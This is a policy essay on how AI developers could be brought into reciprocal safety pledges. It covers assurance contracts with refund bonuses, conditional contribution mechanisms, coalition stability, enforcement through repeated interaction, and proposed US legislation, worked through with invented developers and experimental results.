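The evidence is mixed on how much refunds help by themselves. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 households on behalf of a university and found that promising refunds if the campaign fell short increased donations. But *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that automatic refunds made only a small difference. In the university campaign, donations rose nearly sixfold when the organisers announced that they already had 67% of the money instead of 10%. Similarly,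 having some developers already signed up to a pledge may attract others more than the promise that nobody will be bound alone.

### Paying those who sign if the pledge fails

Tabarrok's solution is to pay people who sign if the threshold is missed. He calls this a dominant assurance contract. A sponsor offers it to *N* people, and it takes effect if at least *K* of them sign. Each signer then pays a price, *S*, for something worth *V* to everyone, including those who didn't sign. If fewer than *K* sign, each signer pays nothing and receives a bonus, *F*. The proof that the contract succeeds assumes that *V* is greater than *S*, and goes like this:

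1. Suppose fewer than *K* − 1 people have signed. One more signature won't save the contract, but anyone who adds theirs will gain *F*.
2. Suppose exactly *K* − 1 have signed. One more person can make the contract succeed by signing, and will gain *V* − *S*.
3. In both cases somebody outside wants to sign, so no failure is an equilibrium.
4. Suppose exactly *K* have signed. A signer who withdrew would lose *V* − *S*, and an outsider who joined would pay *S* for something they already get free. Nobody wants to change, so this is an equilibrium.
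5. If *K* equals *N*, no one can stay out and still benefit. Signing gives *V* − *S* if everybody else signs and *F* if they don't, while staying out gives nothing.

In the last case, signing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. People who expect the contract to fail should sign to get the bonus, and those who expect it to succeed should sign to get the dike.

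The sponsor never has to pay the bonus if everyone behaves as the theory predicts. Tabarrok compares the bonus to deposit insurance, which can prevent a bank run because savers know they would get their money back. In theory the bonus can be tiny, as long as it exceeds the cost of signing. But signers have to trust the sponsor to pay, so it would make sense to put the money in escrow with a third party who must release it if the pledge fails.

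### An example with five developers

Suppose a pledge adds 10 to the score of each of our five developers if it takes effect, and keeping it subtracts 4 from each signer's score. A sponsor offers each signer a bonus of 1 if the pledge fails. The table shows Alder's score.

| Other developers that sign | Threshold of five: Alder signs | Threshold of five: Alder stays out | Threshold of four: Alder signs | Threshold of four: Alder stays out |
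|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 6 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Two or fewer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of five, Alder does better in every row if it signs. Without the bonus, each 1 in the table would become 0, so Alder would gain nothing by signing if it expected anyone else to refuse. Nobody signing would then also be an equilibrium.

With a threshold of four, Alder prefers to stay out if it expects the other four to sign, since it gets 10 without giving up the 4. The most likely result may be that four developers sign and one free-rides, which isn't bad for a safety pledge. But the developers have to agree on which one stays out. If they can't, and each signs with the same probability, signing and staying out have equal expected payoffs when that probability is about 86%. The pledge then fails about one time in seven because two or more developers hold out.

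A threshold of five creates a different problem because any one developer can block the pledge. Suppose Elm values the pledge at only 1. Elm would lose 3 if the pledge took effect with its signature, so it refuses to sign. The other four sign, but the pledge fails and the sponsor pays them 1 each. A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, a forum post about these contracts, made the same objection to using one to save the world, arguing that somebody would refuse to pay for an obscure reason such as worshipping the asteroid.

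The best threshold therefore depends on how sure the drafter is that everyone would gain. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of gaining from the pledge, there is only a 59% chance that all five would gain, but a 92% chance that at least four would.

If the drafter knows that Elm will refuse, it is better to name the other four and require all of them to sign. Each of the four again has a dominant reason to sign, because the pledge can't take effect without its signature. This works only if the pledge is still worth more than 4 to each of them without Elm. That is more plausible for loss of control than for misuse, since misusers may switch to Elm's model.

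After a failed attempt, the drafter also knows which companies refused. Tabarrok suggests that a sponsor might use this information to write a better contract for a second round, but he leaves open how that would affect the first. The prospect of a second round could make the first harder. If Dogwood expects the drafter to drop any company that refuses, it can refuse now, pretend to be as reluctant as Elm, and benefit from the later pledge without being bound by it. The drafter should probably announce that it will make no second offer for some time, and keep to that.

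### What happened when people tried refund bonuses

Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, sometimes with Tabarrok, have produced much of the experimental evidence for these bonuses. They have mostly studied crowdfunding with bonuses proportional to each person's pledge. Zubrickas had earlier developed the theory for this version in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (2014).

In *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019), 120 students at Purdue University played in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own figure. Students could see pledges as they came in and could add to their own but not withdraw. If the group reached the target, every student received their full value, whether or not they had contributed.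 If it didn't, students received a bonus of 0%, 10% or 20% of their pledge.

Overall, groups funded about 40% of projects without a bonus, 50% with the smaller bonus and 60% with the larger one. When two projects were competing for money, the bonus doubled the success rate from about 30% to about 60%. When there was only one project, groups already succeeded 58% of the time without a bonus, and adding a bonus made no significant difference. Competition seems to have made it harder for students to guess where others would put their money.

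*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) compared a 20% bonus on all pledges with a 20% bonus on only those made in the first minute. Two projects always competed with each other.

| Bonus if the project fails | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% on pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

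The difference between the two bonuses wasn't statistically significant, but paying only early contributors was cheaper and led students to pledge sooner. Halfway through, groups with the early bonus had raised 234 of the 300 on average, compared with about 165 in the other groups. When the bonus covered the whole two minutes, many students waited for the final seconds and sometimes misjudged them. Without a bonus, groups that started slowly rarely recovered. Cason and colleagues think students saw low early pledges as a sign that others were free-riding, so they held back too.

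Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a newer experiment by the same three researchers that comes closest to testing a threshold of four out of five. Participants owned assets that a buyer wanted to combine, and several had to agree before any sale went through. Owners who held out could earn more than those who sold, as Alder can in the table. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus for owners who had agreed to a sale that failed increased the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often the group reached the threshold.

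A bonus can be too large. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) tested bonuses of 25, 50 and 75%, and success rates fell when the bonus was very high, as the theory had predicted. In our example, the five developers gain 30 in total if they all sign. With a bonus of 8, the other four would get 32 in total if Dogwood refused, so they could pay Dogwood to refuse and all five would come out ahead. The sponsor should therefore keep its maximum total payout below the developers' total gain from success.

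Tabarrok concludes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses "work". This is a fair summary of these experiments, though he invented the mechanism and helped run some of the experiments. They also tested the idea under easier conditions than the AI industry would present. In the crowdfunding studies, every project was worth at least 20 to every student, so no student was in Elm's position. But the industry does resemble the condition where bonuses helped most, in that developers have several proposals to choose from. For example, Amodei's call for a legal waiting period and a proposal by OpenAI came out on the same day, November 30, 2026.

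Uncertainty about what the pledge is worth to each party is a bigger obstacle in theory. Tabarrok shows that if how much each person values the good is private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the sponsor's most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time, even in a large group. The LessWrong post *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts usually can't raise much money because it is hard to find many people who all value something above a known minimum. A drafter with five developers to persuade can at least try to reduce this uncertainty by talking to each of them first.

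### Letting each developer name its own number

A drafter could ask each developer how many signers it needs in order to join, instead of setting one threshold for everybody. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) studies a mechanism in which each person chooses a minimum number of contributors and offers to contribute if at least that many people do.

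Suppose each signer's care is worth 2 to every developer, so that five signers are worth 10 as before, and signing still costs 4. If three developers sign, each gains 6 − 4 = 2, but if only two sign, each gains nothing. A developer that offers to sign only if at least three do can't end up worse off than if nobody had signed.

Now suppose Alder and Birch ask for at least three signers, Cedar and Dogwood ask for at least four, and Elm makes no offer. The pledge binds the first four because they are the largest group whose conditions all hold. If Dogwood had asked for five, it would have dropped out, leaving too few signers for Cedar. Cedar's exit would then have left too few for Alder and Birch, so the pledge would have bound no one. If Cedar had asked for only three, the pledge would still have bound Alder, Birch and Cedar after Dogwood dropped out.

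Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if people keep to risk-free offers and revise them over time in response to one another, the process can settle only where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In this example, if all five developers had the same payoffs, at least four would sign. The fifth might not, because a lone holdout gets 8 and would get only 6 by joining. In their laboratory experiment, the stable outcomes fitted the theory, and people contributed significantly more often than when they decided without conditions. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends the method to offers of different sizes, which would let Alder promise 30 days of testing if the industry's total reached 120 days.

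This method seems to work better than a single threshold when developers disagree about whose participation matters. It also gives the drafter specific demands to negotiate over. If Dogwood's demand for a fifth signer is the only obstacle, the others can ask what would make it accept four. But the method needs several rounds, and a company that has publicly asked for five signers may be embarrassed to settle for four.

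### Offers to pause if others do

Joining thresholds matter most for a pause in AI development, because a developer that pauses alone loses far more than one that runs 30 days of tests alone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the most developed proposal, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. Under their scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are told so they can pause work on similar models. The developers investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once their models meet agreed safety thresholds.

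In one version of the scheme, each developer decides, under public pressure, whether to pause. In another, the developers sign an agreement with one another. In a third, each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The auditor could easily add a joining threshold by making each contract take effect only when the others are signed. Alder loses less by admitting that its model failed if Birch has to pause too, but Birch may hesitate to sign because it would have to pause for a failure at Alder.

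Felstead warns that a formal agreement of this kind might violate US antitrust law. A developer's lawyers may worry more about that risk than about any of the incentives discussed here.

The best-known offer from a developer came on June 4, 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that design their successors. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause for a time if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. It also recognised that a pause needs rules on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

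This was a significant statement from a leading company, but it wasn't yet an assurance contract. Anthropic said what it expected to do but didn't promise to do it. It didn't specify which other developers would have to join or how many would be enough, and there was no text to sign or deadline for signing. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the suggestion depended on agreement from global peers and on enforcement that didn't exist yet. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares only days earlier.

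Tech Trenches, a technology blog, called the June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. That criticism is right if Anthropic meant every rival. It would be much weaker if Anthropic named three or four companies whose agreement would be enough, since everyone could then see which of them was holding out. In a post on November 30, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. That post has similar gaps. According to Tech Trenches, it has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

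Campaigners could ask for something more precise. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called on all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. It received tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions by individual companies.

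A campaigner could ask four chief executives to sign the same sentence: "We will stop training new frontier models for 90 days from June 1 if Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood have all signed by May 1 and the agreed auditor can confirm that all four have stopped." An executive who would sincerely pause if the others did would risk very little by signing, and would have to give a reason for refusing other than the worry that competitors would keep training.

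Signatures would be weaker evidence of sincerity, however. Public praise for signing works like a small bonus, and a company that doesn't want a pause can sign to get it if it expects another company to refuse. The forum discussion that raised the asteroid-worshipper also included a prediction that some people would sign these contracts only for the bonus and might try to sabotage them. This concern is greatest when the threshold requires the signature of a company that everyone knows will never sign.

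### Who could pay for a bonus

Tabarrok's sponsor is an entrepreneur who collects *S* from every signer and profits when the contract succeeds. The 4 that each developer spends on keeping a safety pledge goes to testing and delay, so no sponsor can collect it. The sponsor therefore has to be someone who wants the pledge for its own sake, such as a charitable foundation or a government.

Suppose a foundation offers $10 million to each signer if a pledge that needs all five developers fails. It would have to set aside $40 million, because at most four developers can sign a pledge that fails. If each developer has a 90% chance of gaining from the pledge, and signs only if it would gain, the foundation should expect to pay about $15.5 million. It could reduce the expected payment by talking to the developers before making the offer, or by paying only those that sign in the first month.

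Cason and Zubrickas mention outside donors as a source of money, and calculate that a crowdfunding website could pay for a 10% bonus by charging successful campaigns about 6% more. An organisation that administered many safety pledges might similarly fund bonuses through membership fees, though so few companies may never make enough pledges for the fees to cover the bonuses reliably.

$10 million may not matter to companies this large. Bloomberg put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026. In theory, even a tiny bonus is enough because it is better than nothing when the pledge fails, but in practice signing also carries risks. Felstead describes possible years of litigation and triple damages if a court decided that a pause was an illegal agreement, and no foundation is likely to cover that. A government could offer something more useful than cash, such as an advantage in bidding for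 public contracts, which might also be easier to defend than paying some of the world's richest companies for failing to agree on safety.

### After the pledge takes effect

An assurance contract can get a pledge started, but its main limit is that it doesn't by itself stop a signer from weakening its safeguards later. The residents of Tabarrok's town build their dike once. In the crowdfunding experiments, the computer collected everybody's money as soon as a project succeeded, so no student could sign and then refuse to pay. But a developer that has promised 30 days of testing has to repeat the testing for every release.

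Suppose all five developers sign and the pledge takes effect. If Alder then secretly skips its tests while the others run theirs, it gets 10 instead of 6, which is the same temptation it faced before the contract existed. The prospect of cheating also affects who signs. If Birch expects the others to cheat, it can no longer count on a benefit of 10, so signing is no longer dominant. Cedar, meanwhile, can sign without intending to run the tests.

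A drafter can reduce the incentive to break part of the pledge by collecting its cost at the start. The pledge could require each signer to deposit the cost of a year of outside testing into an account that only the testers can use. A signer would then save no money by cancelling the tests, although it could still save time by releasing a model before the testers had finished. Most safeguards are harder to prepay because running them slows a developer down or turns customers away every day, so signers will need a continuing reason to keep them.

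## Making it pay to join and to stay

A safety pledge will last only if its members do better by staying than by leaving. Economists call this internal stability. They add a second condition, external stability, which holds when no outsider would do better by joining. An agreement that meets both conditions is self-enforcing, meaning that its membership stays the same without a court to enforce it.

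The idea comes from research on cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) analysed a group of firms that keeps prices up while smaller competitors outside the group sell at the same high price. The outsiders get a disproportionate share of the benefit. Even so, if the number of firms is finite and they all have the same costs, there is always a stable cartel of some size. Safety pledges have a similar problem with outsiders, because if Alder, Birch and Cedar pay to make a disaster less likely, Dogwood benefits from the lower risk without paying.

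### Three members out of six

This example adds a sixth invented developer, Fir. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 to adopt, and each developer that adopts it makes every one of the six, including itself, better off by 2. A developer that adopts it alone pays 5 and gets back 2, so it loses 3. If all six adopt it, each pays 5 and gets back 12, so each gains 7.

Suppose also that the members of a pledge decide together whether to adopt the safeguard, and then keep their word. They would adopt it if there were three of them, but not if there were only two, since each would then give up 5 to gain 4.

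| Members | Each member's score | Each outsider's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 6 |
| Four | 3 | 8 |
| Five | 5 | 10 |
| Six | 7 | – |

A pledge is stable only when it has three members. If Cedar leaves a pledge with Alder and Birch, the other two drop the safeguard and Cedar's score falls from 1 to 0. If Dogwood joins the three of them, its score falls from 6 to 3. In any larger pledge, a member gains by leaving. If all six had signed, for example, Fir would raise its score from 7 to 10 by leaving. A pledge with fewer than three members achieves nothing, but an outsider loses nothing by joining it, so it should grow to three.

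At that size the six developers score 21 in total, half the 42 they could have had. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) applies this model to treaties between countries and points out that the decision to join has become a game of Chicken. Each player would rather leave the work to the others, but will do it if too few of them do.

Barrett's formula for the stable size is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, so the stable size is three. Unfortunately, a larger benefit can make the stable size smaller, as the next table shows with the cost of the safeguard fixed at 5.

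| Benefit to each developer per adopter | Stable number of members | Total score at that size | Total score if all six adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 38 | 114 |
| 2 | 3 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

All six developers will join only when there is almost nothing to gain. When the safeguard is very valuable, joining is worthwhile even if only two developers do it, and the other four can stay out.

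The stable number also stays the same as the industry grows. With 12 developers and a benefit of 2, three would still join, and the industry would get only a quarter of the possible gain. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) had similarly found, using two different models, that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

Requiring all six signatures, as some assurance contracts do, would prevent this only if the other five could convince Fir that they won't sign a smaller pledge. If Fir refuses, they can still get 5 each by adopting the safeguard without it, so Fir has good reason to expect that they will. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than they need to take effect. This suggests to him that minimum membership requirements mostly help countries coordinate and do less to stop free-riding.

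These results depend on simple models. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus about small coalitions rests on examples with particular formulas. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that a coalition can start small and become large if its members cooperate only partially. But broad agreements tend to be shallow, so a drafter may have to choose between a demanding pledge with three members and a modest one with six.

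Barrett also warns against applying his theory to companies without adjustment. Where the law allows companies to cooperate, they can sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it, which countries usually can't. An enforceable contract would stop Fir from leaving, but it couldn't make Fir sign.

### Staying honest over many releases

So far this section has assumed that members keep their word. Barrett argues that once a pledge has dealt with free-riding, little more is needed to secure compliance. The worst a member can do by cheating is to act as it would if it left, so a threat that stops it from leaving should also stop it from cheating. But the other members can only carry out the threat if they notice the cheating.

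Suppose Alder gets 3 in each period in which everyone keeps their safeguards. If it secretly weakens its own, it gets 5 instead. Once its rivals find out, they retaliate by permanently weakening theirs, and Alder gets 1 in every later period.

Whether cheating pays depends on Alder's discount factor, *δ*, which is how much it values a point in the next period compared with one now. It reflects both Alder's patience and the chance that there will be a next period. If Alder keeps its safeguards, its total is

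3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*)

If it weakens them and its rivals respond in the next period, its total is

5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

The first total is at least as large as the second when *δ* is 0.5 or more. If the rivals need four periods to find out, Alder gets 5 four times before its score drops to 1. Keeping the safeguards is then better only if *δ*⁴ is at least 0.5, which means a *δ* of about 0.84 or more. With a delay of 12 periods, *δ* would have to be about 0.94 or more.

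All three results follow the same rule. Alder keeps its word if a point earned when its rivals respond is worth at least half as much to it as a point today. Even a patient company will cheat if it thinks there is only a 40% chance that the race will still be going by then.

A large prize for coming first can also undo cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the safeguards is worth 30 to Alder. Weakening them is worth 14 if its rivals respond after one period and about 23.8 if they take four. Suppose weakening them also raises Alder's chance of a decisive victory by 20 percentage points. Alder will then cheat for a prize worth more than 80 if its rivals respond after one period, or more than about 31 if they take four.

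A known end date is even worse. If everyone knows that the tenth release will be the last, nobody can retaliate after it, so everyone weakens their safeguards for that release. But then keeping strong safeguards for the ninth release earns no reward in the tenth, so everyone weakens them for the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier release, back to the first.

Real developers don't know when the race will end, but a strong belief that somebody will soon pull decisively ahead can have a similar effect. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. One possible remedy is a large deposit that each member pays at the start and loses if outside investigators find, even after the race is over, that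 it cheated.

Rivals also have to be willing to retaliate. Suppose Fir skips the safeguard for one period and, as punishment, agrees to adopt it alone in the next period while the other five stop. Each of the five gets 2 in that period, but would get 7 if they forgave Fir and all six adopted the safeguard. They would much rather forgive, and since Fir knows this, it can cheat again.

With three developers, the punishment is credible because the other two would get 2 each by punishing Fir and only 1 each by forgiving it. With four, the other three would get 3 each by forgiving it, so the punishment is no longer credible. The largest group that can credibly punish a member in this way therefore has three developers, the same as the stable size in the first table. Larger groups need punishments that reduce the punishers' own payoffs by less.

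### Benefits that outsiders don't get

Joining the pledge lowers a developer's score by 5 and returns 2, a net loss of 3. Suppose members also receive an excludable benefit worth 3, which outsiders can't get. If all six developers join, each scores 10, the same as it would score by leaving. Nobody gains by leaving, so the full pledge is stable, and a slightly larger benefit would make leaving worse than staying. A penalty of 3 on outsiders would have the same effect as the benefit, because a developer that left would score 7 instead of 10, and members without the benefit also score 7. Members can also withhold the benefit from a developer that cheats without lowering their own safeguards, which makes the threat much easier to believe.

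This benefit has to last as long as the pledge does, whereas a sponsor pays the refund bonuses described in the previous section only if a pledge fails. The benefit is therefore most practical when members create it themselves, but a benefit that members create is small while there are few of them.

Suppose each member shares information worth 0.7 to every other member. The fourth developer to join gets 2.1 from the first three, which is less than the 3 it needs. The sixth gets 3.5 from the first five, so it joins. The pledge now has two stable sizes, three and six, and can easily get stuck at three. A drafter could prevent this by making the pledge take effect only when five developers have signed, after which the sixth should follow.

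The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. It also penalized outsiders by restricting members' trade in the chemicals with them, so a country that stayed out risked losing most of its market. Almost every country eventually joined. Barrett contrasts the treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no comparable way to deter free-riders.

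But the ozone problem was unusually easy. According to Barrett, banning the chemicals was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted to do it even if no other country did. The treaty still had to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members. The treaty is therefore good evidence that penalties can bring in reluctant latecomers, but weaker evidence that they can persuade the leading producers to accept something they would otherwise refuse, and an AI pledge would need to do both.

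In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus studied a harder case, a proposed "climate club" whose members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested it in a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no effective club survived. Small tariffs attracted wide membership when the carbon price was $25, but at $100 even the highest tariff fell well short. Likewise, if the safeguard in our example cost 8 instead of 5, the extra benefit needed to keep everyone in would rise from 3 to 6.

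Also in 2015, David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued that climate negotiators should replace separate national pledges with a common commitment, summed up as "I will if you will". In a simple version, each participant proposes a level of commitment, and the lowest proposal binds everyone.

Suppose the six developers in our example each vote for a number of units of the safeguard, from 0 to 10, and the rule sets everyone's level at the lowest vote. If Alder promises one more unit on its own, it pays 5 and gets 2. If its vote raises the level for all six by one unit, it pays 5 and gets 12. Alder should therefore vote for 10, and it loses nothing by this if another developer votes for less. The same reasoning leads the other developers to vote for 10, even if they are selfish.

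This works only if everyone has agreed in advance to be bound by the result. It also fails if one participant cares much less than the others. If a unit is worth less than about 0.83 to Elm, Elm loses from each additional unit and votes for 0, which then applies to everyone. The drafter then has to leave Elm out or offer it something to join. The method also needs a single number that participants can compare, such as a carbon price, and AI safety doesn't have an obvious one.

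### What AI developers could get for joining

There are several benefits that developers might value enough to join a pledge, though each has difficulties.

| Benefit | Who would provide it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about threats | Other members | Withholding them from outsiders can endanger the public |
| Government contracts | Governments | A new government can change the rules |
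| Cheaper insurance | Insurers | Nobody can insure the worst disasters in full |
| Protection from lawsuits | Legislatures | People harmed by AI bear the cost |
| Access to computing power | Chip makers, cloud companies or governments | Suppliers lose sales by refusing outsiders |

Warnings are the easiest benefit to start with, because developers already have them. Alder could tell other members about attempts to steal its weights, new ways to get around a model's refusals, or groups of accounts that seem to be distilling its models. But if Alder doesn't tell Elm about a dangerous trick, someone may use it on Elm's model to attack people who have no say in the pledge. I think members should share urgent warnings with everyone and reserve other benefits, such as joint testing tools and early access to safety research, for themselves.

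Government contracts are probably the best incentive for companies that want a lot of government business. A government can easily refuse to buy from a company that hasn't joined, and it can stop buying from a member that cheats. Contracts wouldn't give it much influence over a developer that sells mainly to consumers or to other countries.

An insurer could charge members less if their safeguards reduced expected claims, and it would have its own reasons to check that they did. But its prices would mostly reflect ordinary losses, such as those from faulty products or data breaches. The risk of a catastrophe that would bankrupt both the developer and the insurer would have little effect on the premium, although the pledge is mainly meant to prevent such a catastrophe.

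Protection from lawsuits could be very valuable to developers, but it would remove one of their reasons to be careful. Amodei opposes it for companies that merely comply with AI laws, and argues that they should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees. A more limited protection might stop plaintiffs from using warnings that members share with each other as evidence against those members.

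Access to computing power may be the strongest inducement, since nobody can train a frontier model without it. But a chip maker gains nothing by turning Elm away, and if only one refuses, Elm can buy from another. Established developers could also use a rule against such sales to keep out new competitors, which is a serious problem under competition law.

### Making membership compulsory

A law can make the safeguard mandatory. In our example, a developer that skips the safeguard saves 3, so a regulator that catches every offender must set the fine above 3. If it catches only half of them, the fine must be above 6. All six developers then adopt the safeguard and score 7 each, without waiting for one another or finding a sponsor to pay for a bonus. A developer like Elm that loses from the safeguard also has to comply, if the law covers it and the fine is large enough.

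The US had only part of such a system in late November 2026. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the federal government relied mainly on voluntary measures, while several states had gone further. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

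Amodei's November 30 essay proposed five elements for a much stronger law:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block training as well as release.
- Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
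- Developers would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successors.
- A developer whose model reached a set level of capability would need matching safeguards before going further.

The power to stop training is the biggest change. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that it would be close to a licence to train. Parekh reports that Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making their models safer. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter in most areas.

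OpenAI's proposals that month were less specific about enforcement. On November 22, Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to cross common limits until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity could supply the single number that a common commitment needs, but developers would first have to agree on how to calculate it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Comparing these figures directly would therefore make Anthropic look much closer to the limit than it is. Measuring perplexity per character should remove most of this difference. *OpenAI's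 chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be. The proposal also didn't specify who would verify that a developer had earned the right to exceed the limit, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026).

OpenAI's November 30 post, *People must remain in control of the future*, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that the post gave government no role.

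However, OpenAI has supported legislation elsewhere. In September it asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). On November 4 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for enforceable standards and ways to shut down dangerous systems. *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026) quotes Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, who questioned this support given OpenAI's opposition to earlier regulation. In 2024, for example, it opposed a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

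Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, which makes a federal law more likely. But President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Senate majority at 56 to 44, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### Who would write the rules

Some critics think companies are asking for regulation because they expect to control it. Economists call this regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's first essay, Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was already winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that the proposed system would depend on evaluators with close ties to Anthropic and its investors.

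Such rules don't necessarily benefit the leading company. A capability threshold normally affects the leader first, giving rivals time to catch up while the leader improves its safeguards. A rule requiring every developer to have an expensive safety department would be more suspect, because small companies would find it much harder to afford.

Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill before Amodei's essay. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes rules that would spare most small companies. A developer of very large models would be covered only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. The government could block a model only if it could foresee that the model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological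 weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. The bill would also override some state laws.

That is far weaker than what Amodei proposed on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, who agreed with much of the essay but said Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He said the draft was the only federal bill the company had supported, and suggested that someone write the law Amodei described to see whether Anthropic would back it. Anthropic's response would be a much better test of its intentions than another essay.

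Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, have a different worry, which would remain even if Anthropic were completely sincere. Common Dreams reports their argument that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. Companies might therefore continue to take serious risks with official approval. A law should therefore put the burden of proof on developers, so that a model stays blocked when testers can't tell whether it is safe. The regulator should also choose the testers and pay them from a levy on all developers, since a tester that relies on Alder for its next contract has a reason to give Alder the benefit of the doubt.

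## Checking that rivals comply

A developer that makes a reciprocal promise has to find out what its rivals are doing, which a unilateral promise doesn't require. If Alder will give outside testers 30 days only as long as its rival Birch does the same, Alder needs to know how long Birch's testers had. Birch also has to expect Alder to discover any cheating, because cheating is more attractive when discovery is slow or unlikely.

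### What outsiders can see

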